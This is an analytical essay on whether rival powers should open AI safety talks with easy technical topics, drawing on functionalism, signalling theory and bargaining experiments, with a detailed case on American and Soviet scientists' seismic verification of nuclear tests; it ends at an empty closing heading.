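# The order of topics in AI safety talks between rival powers: does starting with easy technical subjects build lasting cooperation?

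## Unofficial talks between rivals and the case for easy topics first

Agenda sequencing is the choice of which subjects to discuss first and which to postpone. An organiser of talks between rival states can open with the subject that divides them, which is usually the reason for meeting, or with something both sides can discuss at little risk, such as a list of definitions or a technical problem that engineers in both countries already work on. Organisers often choose the safer opening and hope that success there will carry over to harder subjects. This is the easy-first strategy. The hard-first strategy starts with the central or most dangerous subject.

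Diplomats have long had to decide which topics to take up first in nuclear and regional talks, and the same question now arises for talks on artificial intelligence. In 2026 the presidents of the United States and China announced that their governments would resume official talks on AI. R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, two American participants in an unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts, discuss the announcement in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and say bluntly that the two governments do not trust each other on AI.

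### Tracks and confidence-building measures

Practitioners sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials acting for their governments, as at Camp David in 1978, when President Carter and his officials negotiated with President Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Begin of Israel. Only Track 1 talks can commit a state. Because officials have this power, whatever they say may later count as their government's position, so they keep to approved language, and the meetings often stop when relations break down.

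Track 1.5 talks bring together non-officials and serving officials who attend in a private capacity. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, officials in these talks can go past their talking points and try out an idea before it enters the policy process. The channel may also stay open after formal talks have collapsed. The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, which the American scholar Susan Shirk founded in 1993 for participants from China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas, uses this format. Nothing participants say binds a government. The degree to which officials really act in a private capacity depends on the individual and on what their ministry expects to hear afterwards.

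Track II talks bring together experts, scientists and former officials, but no serving officials, and none of the participants can make commitments on anyone's behalf. The American diplomat Joseph Montville first used the term in print in 1981. In *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), he repeats his fuller definition from 1987, which says that the process helps official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view, without the demands of formal bargaining, and that it does not replace relations between governments. The famous example is the Oslo talks, which began as a Norwegian scholar's unofficial initiative, became official (Track I) talks, and ended in the 1993 accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization.

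Governments get mostly ideas from Track II, along with deniability. Edelman, who has worked in government, points out that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of dialogue or a fifty-page study. They can use what an unofficial group produces or reject it, and rejection is fairly common. *Track 2 Dialogues*, an evidence review for USIP (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), cites the Geneva Accord of 2003. Well-connected but unofficial Israelis and Palestinians wrote this complete plan for a two-state settlement, but no Israeli government has adopted it.

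Writers use these labels differently. Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes processes whose members range from people with no official role to officials acting privately, and Burgess, in *Conducting Track II*, does not distinguish unofficial work by officials from unofficial work by others. A retired general who will brief the ministry next week is formally a Track II participant, but in practice the general's role is close to Track 1.5.

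Private talks on any track matter to a government only if their effects spread from the participants to other people, practices or policies, which Fisher and colleagues call transfer. The USIP guide recommends planning for transfer, through confidential briefings and memos to officials or through speeches and articles for the public. Montville regards transfer as the unsolved part. Israeli and Palestinian negotiators at Oslo had known each other for years and come to trust each other, but he could not say how to pass that trust on to leaders and publics who had not been there.

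A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as a notification, a hotline or a visit, that reduces fear and misreading between rivals. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states, including the main members of both Cold War alliances, agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. A neighbour who saw tanks moving could then check them against an announced exercise, though the measure did not require any state to remove tanks. Such measures address accidents and false alarms but do little about a state that intends to attack, since that state can also announce a manoeuvre. Experts may devise a measure in Track II talks, but as a rule only governments can put it into effect.

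### The arguments for starting easy

The oldest argument comes from David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, who published *A Working Peace System* in 1943. Mitrany thought that plans for a world federation had the order wrong, because they required states to settle the question of sovereignty before they had done anything together. He proposed separate international bodies for separate practical needs, such as railways, shipping or aviation, each with only as much authority as its task required. States would give up too little control at any one time to fight over it. As people came to rely on the services, they would have more to lose from a return to conflict. Under this approach, known as functionalism, an organiser would start with shared needs and leave constitutional questions for later.

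*Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French reassessment of Mitrany, finds his arguments still relevant but objects to their overly rational picture of how states behave. This picture assumes that states act mainly on common needs, and it can make it seem that experts could settle political conflicts by debating them. The objection applies with some force to a technical seminar between rivals, because the engineers may agree on everything while their governments still disagree about who should be strongest.

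Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, explained the mechanism that Mitrany had left vague. *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) studies the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six states had placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority. In Haas's account, governments integrate one sector, then find that they cannot get the full benefit while neighbouring sectors, such as transport, remain under separate national rules. Firms, unions and officials who gain from the common authority press for more of it, and governments extend it. Haas called this spillover.

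Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in a chapter that tries to restore the theory's original terms, complain that writers have since used "spillover" for different phenomena. Two of its senses matter for the order of topics. In the first, one task depends on another. For example, a common coal market works badly without common freight rates. In the second, people learn to work together and take the habit with them to the next subject. The Coal and Steel Community had both. A dialogue between experts has mostly the second, because an agreed glossary still works even if the experts never discuss missiles.

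Haas's case, the founding example of spillover, is also hard to use as a model for starting with easy topics, because coal and steel were not a low-stakes subject in 1950. Both were needed to wage war, France and Germany had quarrelled over the Ruhr for decades, and the French government proposed the pool to make another war between the two countries impossible. The six members were also on the same side in the Cold War. Even so, their first attempt to extend cooperation to defence, through a common army, failed when the French National Assembly rejected it in 1954.

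Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, worked on the harder problem of enemies who already threaten each other. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he proposed "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT, which he described as an arms race in reverse. One side announces a small conciliatory move, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other has promised anything, and invites a response. If the rival reciprocates, the next move can carry more risk. If the rival takes advantage, the initiator stops and has lost little, because Osgood's rules forbid any step that would weaken its capacity to retaliate. The moves should also vary in kind so that they do not combine to weaken the initiator in one area. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* offers the same method as an alternative to escalation over Ukraine. *Costly Signals*, from the Geneva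 Centre for Security Policy, makes a similar case that small steps between Russia and Ukraine can together create the trust and momentum for a more ambitious agenda.

Each of Osgood's steps is an act that carries some risk for the side that takes it. President Kennedy took a modest step of this kind in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states refrained. Organisers who invoke this tradition should note that a two-day workshop on terminology is different, because neither side gives anything up by attending.

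Some more modest arguments for starting with easy topics do not depend on integration theory. One is that rival delegations often lack a shared vocabulary, and some of their disagreements turn out to be about words. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), for example, notes that "AI safety" has no agreed definition, and that China defines the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security than Western governments do. Two delegations that try to negotiate a limit on "unsafe" systems before discovering this difference may waste the meeting.

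Unofficial talks can also build personal ties. During the Oslo negotiations a Palestinian participant fell dangerously ill, and the press reported Israelis in tears at his bedside. Fisher and colleagues summarise decades of research suggesting that contact between hostile groups works best when participants have equal status, share a task, meet in a friendly setting and have the support of their institutions. Those conditions are easier to meet when people work on a technical problem than when they argue about who broke the last treaty. Working habits also matter, such as who writes the summary, what participants may share outside the room, and how interpreters handle a term that has no equivalent. Chatham House adds that scientists are more comfortable than political leaders with admitting uncertainty and being challenged, though it concedes that scientific venues are not free of politics.

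Not all practitioners of conflict resolution conclude from this that easy topics should come first. Fisher and colleagues describe a four-phase design in which the parties begin with antagonism and blame, move on to the underlying fears and needs, then invent solutions and finally plan action. The most painful material comes first, on the theory that people cannot solve a problem together while their main grievance is unspoken. The design comes from conflicts over identity, where the injury is a large part of the dispute, so it may fit a negotiation over missile tests less well.

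### What a cheap step reveals

Vocabulary and habits make later talks easier to conduct. Supporters of starting with easy topics make the larger claim that it also builds trust, and the strongest criticism of this claim comes from signalling theory. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) treats trust as a belief about what kind of rival one faces. A trustworthy rival would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit it. But both may behave well when they sacrifice nothing by doing so.

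Suppose, using invented figures, that a government sees a 40% chance that its rival is trustworthy. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 would be trustworthy and 60 would not. The government proposes an easy step, such as a joint seminar, which 95% of the trustworthy rivals and 90% of the untrustworthy ones would accept. Then 38 trustworthy and 54 untrustworthy rivals accept, so a rival that accepts has a 41% chance of being trustworthy. If the government instead proposes a harder step, such as admitting foreign inspectors to a sensitive site, 90% of the trustworthy rivals and 30% of the untrustworthy ones would accept. Then 36 trustworthy and 18 untrustworthy rivals accept, and the chance rises to 67%.

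| | Cheap step | Costly step |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy rivals who accept | 95% | 90% |
| Untrustworthy rivals who accept | 90% | 30% |
| Belief that the rival is trustworthy, after it accepts | 41% | 67% |
| The same belief, after it refuses | 25% | 9% |

On these figures, it would take 21 easy steps to match the 67% from one step that requires real sacrifice, and only if each easy step provided independent evidence. They would hardly be independent, because a rival that sent a delegation to the first seminar for the sake of appearances will send one to the twentieth for the same reason.

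The bottom row of the table supports starting with easy topics. One in ten trustworthy rivals refuses the costly step, perhaps because its generals object or because it fears a trap, and the refusal lowers the other side's belief that it is trustworthy to 9%. Opening with the hardest demand may therefore convince two well-meaning governments that they are enemies.

Kydd's central result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applies it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev's 1988 announcement that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops fits the theory, since a leader planning an attack would have wanted to keep those troops. In the two-stage version of the model, the stakes in the first stage should be high enough that an untrustworthy player would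 rather take the immediate gain, but low enough that a trustworthy player would risk cooperating. The less the players trust each other at the start, the smaller those first stakes should be. Kydd's theory therefore supports starting with small risks, but not with steps that carry no risk.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 subjects, almost all of them undergraduates. A computer paired players at random and assigned each one payoffs that made them "benign" or "hostile". A benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated and $0.67 for defecting against a cooperator. A hostile player earned $0.67 if both cooperated and $1 for defecting against a cooperator. For both types, mutual defection paid $0.33 and cooperating with a defector paid nothing. Players knew their own type and the probability that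 their partner was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three). Each pair played two rounds, and the payoffs in the first ranged from one fifth to twice those in the second.

With these payoffs, a benign player should cooperate in the final round only if the partner's chance of cooperating is above 50%. In the earlier illustration, an easy step that raises a cautious government's belief from 40% to 41% is therefore not enough to justify cooperating, but a step that raises it to 67% would be enough.

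The students behaved roughly as the theory predicts, though with much less success. When the opening stakes were lowest, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so a partner could learn little from such a move. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85% of them, but few benign players took the risk. Pairs of benign players ended up cooperating most often when the opening stakes were intermediate. As the opening stakes rose from a fifth to two fifths of the final ones, hostile players' cooperation fell sharply and benign players' cooperation hardly changed. This matters to organisers because the lowest opening stakes made cooperation much less informative but drew in almost no more benign players.

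The experiment gives less support to Kydd's optimism. His model implies that two benign players can always find a suitable first step, however deep their initial mistrust. In the low-trust condition, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Results from students playing for a dollar may not carry over to foreign ministries, but these failures occurred in a setting about as favourable to the theory as possible, with clear payoffs, known odds and no domestic politics.

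Osgood's method relies on answering good moves with good moves, but *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model in which using reciprocity to induce short-term cooperation makes long-term trust harder to build. If every friendly act reliably earns a reward, an untrustworthy rival will perform friendly acts for the reward, and those acts become weak evidence of trustworthiness. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments on how Americans reacted to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals most changed the minds of the people who least needed reassurance, so they polarized opinion. A government that wins over a rival's doves may leave the rival's hawks more suspicious than before.

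An organiser does not have to choose a politically hard subject, because the theory of signals concerns what each party does and gives up, not how difficult the topic is. Delegates can make speeches about world peace without giving anything up. A technical agenda may require large concessions or none. Deciding where to place a measuring instrument, for example, can require a real concession if it has to go inside one side's test range.

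Some practitioners would say that trust does not matter. Edelman describes the American–Chinese dialogue he takes part in as based on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Two governments that both fear an accident have reason to talk even if they deeply distrust each other, and they can keep an agreement that each can verify. On this view, the best opening subject is a danger both sides already fear, even if it is not an easy one.

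### Lost trades and postponed issues

Taking subjects one at a time has another drawback, whatever the parties' intentions. In a second illustration with invented numbers, party A would gain 6 from a deal on one issue and party B would lose 2. On another issue, A would lose 2 and B would gain 6. If the parties take the issues separately, B rejects the first deal and A rejects the second, so both talks fail. If they use the package approach and negotiate the two together, each party gains 6 and loses 2, for a net gain of 4.

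If the parties take the two issues in turn, B gives way now and A is supposed to give way later. But once A has its gain of 6, the remaining issue offers it only a loss of 2, so A has every reason to delay. Because B can foresee this, the sequence works only if the parties already have the trust it was supposed to create.

Easy subjects can also be more useful as concessions to trade than as early successes. Suppose a minor third issue would give B a gain of 3 at no loss to A. A could offer it in return for B's consent to the deal that leaves B worse off by 2, and B would come out 1 ahead. If the delegations settle the minor issue at the opening meeting to build goodwill, B already has the 3, and nothing offsets the loss of 2 when the deal comes up.

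James Sebenius argued in *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983) that negotiators choose which issues and parties to include, and that adding or removing an issue can make agreement possible where it wasn't before. Removing a divisive subject can rescue a deal just as adding a useful one can, though a stronger party can also add issues simply to extract more. Leaving the worst dispute off the agenda may therefore be sensible, but that depends on whether it was also the only issue one side cared about enough to make concessions.

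In the formal model in *The Game of Negotiations*, two parties with different information bargain over two issues, and the best order depends on when agreements take effect. If each agreement takes effect as soon as they reach it, they settle easy issues first and hard ones later. If nothing takes effect until they have settled everything, they start with the large issue. Both parties prefer agreements that take effect one by one. This is reasonable support for putting easy topics first, provided the early agreements take effect without waiting for the rest. A hotline that opens next month meets this condition, but a consensus paper by professors does not unless a government acts on it. Track II talks also avoid part of the package problem, because experts don't control the things that states would trade. Experts can still design a package, but they may fail to think of one if the agenda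 puts its two halves in different years.

Delaying the hard topics may do harm. *Negotiating Power* (Kteily, Saguy and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments with real and artificial groups of unequal power. Each participant received an invitation from the other group to negotiate, with the consequential issues placed either first or last. Members of weaker groups preferred to discuss those issues first because they saw putting them last as stalling. Members of stronger groups preferred to discuss them last because that order seemed less threatening to their position. In one experiment, described in *International Negotiations and Agenda Setting* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, Palestinians in the West Bank were more willing to negotiate when Israelis proposed starting with the hardest issues, while Jewish Israelis were more willing when the agenda started with less contentious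 ones.

Starting with easy topics thus favors whichever side can accept the status quo, and the other side may notice. Harvard's Program on Negotiation applies the finding by advising the weaker party to propose small issues to get the stronger side to the table, then raise the consequential ones once talks are under way, so that trades become possible. If an easy-first agenda sets no time for the hard subjects, they may never come up, so a weaker party has good reason to ask whether a time has been agreed.

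The experiments measured willingness to start talking and did not follow what happens to an issue postponed for ten years, so the claim that postponed issues harden rests on history and reasoning. While the parties discuss something else, armies deploy the weapon in question, companies invest in it, and politicians make promises about it. The usual example is the 1993 Oslo accords, which put off Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders. The number of Israeli settlers in the West Bank grew by more than half before the parties seriously negotiated these subjects in 2000. But those years also brought the assassination of Prime Minister Rabin and a campaign of bombings, and nobody can say how talks on these subjects would have gone in 1993. Waiting also sometimes helps, because a new government may come in or a technical advance may remove the objection that had blocked a deal.

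### Four tests of durable cooperation

Seven processes have left enough of a record to compare with these theories. Four come from older diplomacy: the work of American and Soviet scientists on verifying nuclear tests, the Middle East arms control talks of 1992 to 1995, the workshops on the South China Sea from 1990, and the American–Chinese nuclear dialogues of 2004 to 2019. Three concern AI: the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the scientists' dialogues on extreme risks, and the official American–Chinese talks since 2024. Participants in almost any dialogue will say it was useful, so all seven are compared here using four stricter tests.

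The mildest test of lasting cooperation is whether talks survive the periodic shocks to relations between rivals, such as a spy case, an election or a clash at sea. A process passes if its members meet again afterwards and resume the work, and fails if a government or funder ends it at the first serious quarrel. Survival alone proves little, because a dialogue can last by avoiding anything a government would bother to stop.

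Starting with easy topics is supposed to help talks move to harder ones, so the most direct test is whether they do. There should be some sign of new progress on a hard subject, such as a joint text, shared data or talks on a position that one side had earlier refused to discuss. Its presence on the agenda is not enough, because delegations can read prepared statements about it for years.

Uptake by governments means that officials adopt something the dialogue produced, such as a phrase, a procedure, a measuring method or a draft. It is hard to observe because unofficial meetings are deniable, and a government that borrows an idea from one has little reason to admit it. The best evidence is a document that contains the borrowed element and was written after the dialogue developed it, together with a participant who took it to officials. For official talks, the corresponding question is whether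 ministries adopted the understandings reached there as policy.

Changed conduct is the hardest standard to meet and the one that ultimately matters. It requires a state to do something it would otherwise not have done, or to refrain from something it would have done. Opening a site to inspectors or halting a deployment counts. A joint statement that describes what both governments were already doing counts as uptake at most.

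It would be unfair to expect every meeting to pass all four tests. Fisher and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred dialogue projects that USIP funded, in which over half aimed mainly at relationships and just over 30% at a concrete outcome such as a proposal. USIP itself advises being clear about objectives and keeping them achievable. The tests apply to the claim that an easy start leads to durable cooperation, so an organiser who claims only to have introduced people to each other need not pass them.

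### Selection and confounding

Even a process that passes every test does not show that the order of topics was the reason. Organisers tend to pick easy subjects when the parties would refuse anything else. They therefore often use easy-first in the worst relationships, and a simple comparison will make it look weaker than it is. There is also a bias in the other direction, because talks of any sort take place mostly where both sides see some use in them. According to a Princeton University policy report on American support for Track II, such work is likely to help less where the parties do not think negotiation is in their interest and outside powers gain from continued conflict, as in Syria, Lebanon and Bahrain. Meetings that never happened are missing from the record, and meetings that collapsed early leave few memoirs. Participants who had given years to the work wrote much of what survives.

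The other problem is confounding, since a third factor may produce both the good dialogue and the good result. The most obvious one is the overall political relationship. When two governments are growing friendlier, unofficial talks last longer, delegations get permission to discuss harder subjects, and officials are readier to adopt ideas. All of that can happen whatever the first topic was. Edelman says the wider relationship has always hindered the American–Chinese dialogue on AI. Causation can also run the other way, because a hard subject may reach the agenda after the governments have already decided to act on it. Hass adds that progress in those meetings has been uneven, with sessions that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements, which makes it easy to credit an improvement to whatever came just before it.

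Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations statistically, and the wider literature gives little help. Fisher and colleagues warn that some of the evidence on dialogue is dubious and that there is no evidence on some aspects of its effectiveness. Random assignment would settle the matter, but it has been used only in experiments where students choose moves or survey participants judge invitations. The historical cases can still show who proposed the first subject and why, what the rival gave up by agreeing to it, when the harder subject appeared, and whether a minister had changed course before or after. Dating these events can make one explanation much more likely than another in a single case. One clear case of a hard subject succeeding first would also disprove the claim that an easy start is necessary, but it would not show how often hard starts fail.

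## American and Soviet scientists and the verification of nuclear tests

Nuclear testing comes closest to a case where unofficial talks began with a hard subject and succeeded. From the 1950s, the American and Soviet governments disagreed about whether to stop testing, and much of the argument was about seismology. A ban would be worth little if one side could test in secret, so negotiators needed to know whether instruments could detect an underground explosion, tell it from an earthquake and measure its size. Scientists could work on those questions together, but every answer helped one side or the other in the political argument.

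### Pugwash and the treaty of 1963

Many of these scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where the first took place in 1957. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* calls them the first modern Track II meetings, because participants spoke as individuals, and credits them with laying groundwork for the 1963 test ban treaty. The Soviet participants were less independent than this description suggests. In January 1960 Joseph Rotblat of Pugwash proposed a meeting in Geneva to help settle technical disagreements in the official test-ban talks. The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences then asked the Communist Party's Central Committee whether to send a delegation, according to party archives cited in *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995).

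Scientific training did not settle the disagreements between Soviet and American scientists. In the late 1950s, according to Kai-Henrik Barth, they divided along national lines over what the instruments could do, which theories were valid and how to interpret the data.

By 1963 the main dispute was over inspections. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) recounts that American opponents of a ban claimed the Soviet Union could weaken the seismic signal of a blast 300-fold by setting it off in a huge, deep cavern. The American government wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, up to five times a year according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the Soviet government would not agree. The parties banned tests everywhere except underground.

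The 1963 treaty therefore dealt with the easier issue first, in a sense. It banned the tests that each side could detect from abroad and postponed the question of underground tests. A treaty banning those followed only in 1996, and in the meantime both countries conducted hundreds of them.

### Measuring an explosion from abroad

In 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), Washington had considered limits of 75 and 100 kilotons, either of which seismic stations abroad could have monitored. The defence secretary insisted on 150. The Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, though both governments said they were observing it.

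To estimate the yield of a distant test, seismologists measure the first waves to arrive, called P waves, and convert their amplitude into a magnitude, M. They then find the yield in kilotons, q, from the formula

M = A + B log q + bias correction,

where A and B come from past tests of known size. The correction is needed because rock differs from place to place. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the signal, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets it through, so a Soviet explosion looks larger than an equal one in Nevada. The error can be very large. In 1965 the Nevada formula turned an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska into one of 300 kilotons.

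In 1977, the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that estimates of Soviet test yields needed a correction, but as a precaution they recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the American government repeatedly accusing the Soviet Union, from 1981 on, of having probably broken the 150-kiloton limit.

Random error remained, and American officials put it at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or lower, and about the same chance of being measured above 600, so a government that cheated could not count on the error to hide the violation. Seismologists can also reduce the error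 by combining independent methods. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√Z. Two methods with a factor of two give 1.6, and three give 1.5. The additional methods use other kinds of seismic waves, which stations inside the Soviet Union could record better.

Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral. Christopher Paine had drafted test-ban legislation as a congressional aide and later joined the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the American environmental group behind the 1986 project. But in 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found no technical basis for the charge of Soviet violations.

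### The agreement of 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and stopped Soviet testing on 6 August. The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda and said nobody could verify it. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed at a conference in Copenhagen that scientists build their own network to detect explosions, without waiting for governments.

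Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, had a similar idea. He recalls in *Thomas C. Cochran Oral History* (Cochran, 2026) that he first thought of placing seismic stations around the Nevada test site, then realised that no one would pay for a project that monitored only the United States. He drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev proposing stations in both countries. The attempt ended when a Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to join the moratorium.

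Cochran presented the plan again in May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow organised by Velikhov and the American physicist Frank von Hippel. Velikhov signed an agreement for the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman, signed for the NRDC. Before the trip, the two Americans had briefed the State Department, which neither endorsed nor opposed the project. The NRDC then had about a month to start work. It raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the seismologist Charles Archambeau recruited a field team, mainly from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California.

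The Americans reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment and learned that they could not go to Kazakhstan. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports from Kremlin documents that the Soviet military strongly opposed the experiment. In Spencer's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, Velikhov says that defence officials considered even 300 kilometres from the test site too close and spoke of high treason. The Politburo called for more study, and Gorbachev made no final decision but left Velikhov more or less free to continue.

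Cochran and Velikhov broke the deadlock by signing a memorandum stating that the research did not require recording nuclear tests. The stations would shut down if Soviet testing resumed. Cochran now says that Velikhov never obtained all his permissions, but the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) is a formal approval dated 9 July, the day the Americans set up their first station. In it, the committee also instructed the party's propaganda department to publicise the project in *Pravda* and on television.

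By the end of August three stations were working, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. The teams began with portable instruments on the surface and later added high-frequency seismometers in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there was less noise. High frequencies help because an earthquake can drown out a small explosion at lower ones. Norwegian recordings from 14 September 1979 show a distant earthquake in the band from 1.2 to 3.2 hertz and a Soviet test of only half a kiloton in the band from 3.2 to 5.2 hertz. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) cites a calculation suggesting that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a limit of one kiloton even if the tester muffled explosions in caverns. The first Kazakh data were consistent with the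 calculation's assumptions.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. Before each test, a military official flew to the stations and sealed the instruments. The team had trouble getting back to restart them, so the instruments were idle about half the time. The shutdowns hurt the project less than they might have, because its purpose was to show that nobody could test in secret, and they gave the NRDC advance notice of tests that the Soviet government had never announced before.

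The stations could also record American tests. A P wave loses the same share of its strength in either direction between Nevada and Kazakhstan, so recordings of Nevada tests helped the seismologists work out the disputed correction for Soviet tests. Their preliminary results were consistent with the Soviet Union having kept to the 150-kiloton limit.

American officials approved the export of the equipment in little more than a week, but they obstructed the other half of the exchange. When the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to Nevada in September 1986, the administration said they could see the proposed station sites only if they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method of measuring yield. The Soviet side refused, so the two teams worked in California instead and chose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps. Soviet seismologists did not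 visit the Nevada stations until 1988.

### The official experiment of 1988

CORRTEX uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. But for a test of about 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also cannot detect a secret test, because someone has to drill the hole beforehand. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

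In 1987 specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help diplomats with the threshold treaty. In December the two governments agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country would measure one explosion at the other's test site. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

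According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet estimate, from distant seismic stations, was 140 kilotons, which matched the planned yield. The CORRTEX readings were within the method's stated margin of error, but the Soviet news agency TASS reported an American "violation". In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. After two more years of negotiation on verification protocols, the Senate consented unanimously to ratification on 25 September 1990.

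The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* presents the official experiment as an innovative answer to a longstanding problem. In *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine thinks the administration was trying to take the lead from the independent scientists and keep testing alive. Frank Gaffney, from the opposing camp, provided evidence for this view. Soon after leaving a senior Pentagon post in 1988, he wrote that officials who wanted to slow a full test ban valued CORRTEX's limitations because work on it used up time. Still, the official experiment put each side's experts at the other's test site, whereas the NRDC's seismologists had never got nearer than about 200 kilometres.

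### Technical, but not easy

An organiser who wanted an easy technical subject could have chosen earthquake prediction, which seismologists in both countries studied and which threatened neither government. Test monitoring, by contrast, required the Soviet Union to let foreigners bring sensitive instruments into a closed military region. In signalling theory this was a costly step, and the Soviet generals' objections are good evidence that the cost was real.

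The organisers did postpone some things. They left out the demand that Reagan join the moratorium, and they gave up recording Soviet tests. These concessions narrowed the experiment, but it still addressed the question on which a test ban was supposed to depend.

Verification was the stated obstacle to a test ban, but only partly the real one. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, describe unreliable monitoring as both a reason for distrust and a pretext for delay. Van der Vink and Paine go further, arguing that successive American administrations wanted to keep developing weapons that needed testing. If so, no amount of seismic data would have persuaded them, and the events of 1986 to 1990 mostly support this.

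The data could still persuade other people. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Paine, then working for one of the measure's sponsors, had set up a display about the Kazakh stations where members would pass on their way to vote. The Senate did not agree, but the administration had to accept a compromise that committed it to new talks in stages, starting with the threshold treaty. An experiment that removes a pretext can therefore be useful even when it does not change a government's mind, provided somebody else can put pressure on that government.

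### The scientists or Gorbachev?

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, makes the fullest case for the scientists' influence. In *On the Consequences of Bombing and the Origins of Spaghetti*, Evangelista (2020) describes a strategy in which scientists from both countries would encourage restraint on one side and then work together to persuade the other to reciprocate. In a 1995 article, he argues that the centralised Soviet system made this easier in one respect. Few people could reach the leadership, but ideas that did reach it had a good chance of becoming policy. After 1989 the scientists could campaign more freely but achieved less.

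Other observers credit Gorbachev, or the pressure that Reagan's military spending put on him. The dates partly support crediting Gorbachev, who stopped testing nine months before the Moscow workshop. Von Hippel and his colleagues had been meeting Soviet scientists since 1983, but he says in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021) that they did not know whether these scientists had any influence until Gorbachev took over. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) himself lists other causes of Soviet restraint, including the cost of the arms race and a genuine fear of nuclear war.

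Soviet policy had shown some flexibility even before Gorbachev. In 1979 American negotiators proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and a few months later Brezhnev's government accepted. By then the United States had restricted technology exports because of the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it withdrew the offer. Velikhov also says that in 1983, after meeting American scientists in Washington, he helped persuade the Soviet leadership to suspend tests of anti-satellite weapons, but his account is the only evidence for this.

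Gorbachev's support was probably indispensable. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed opening a secret laser site to American visitors, but the Central Committee refused, and he got them in only two years later, when the political climate had changed. But a leader can stop testing without inviting foreign seismologists to watch, and the Reagan administration was not asking to send any. Velikhov, Cochran and their colleagues came up with that idea, and they had the equipment in Moscow before the Politburo had decided. It seems unlikely that American instruments would have been in Kazakhstan in 1986 without these scientists.

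### What lasted

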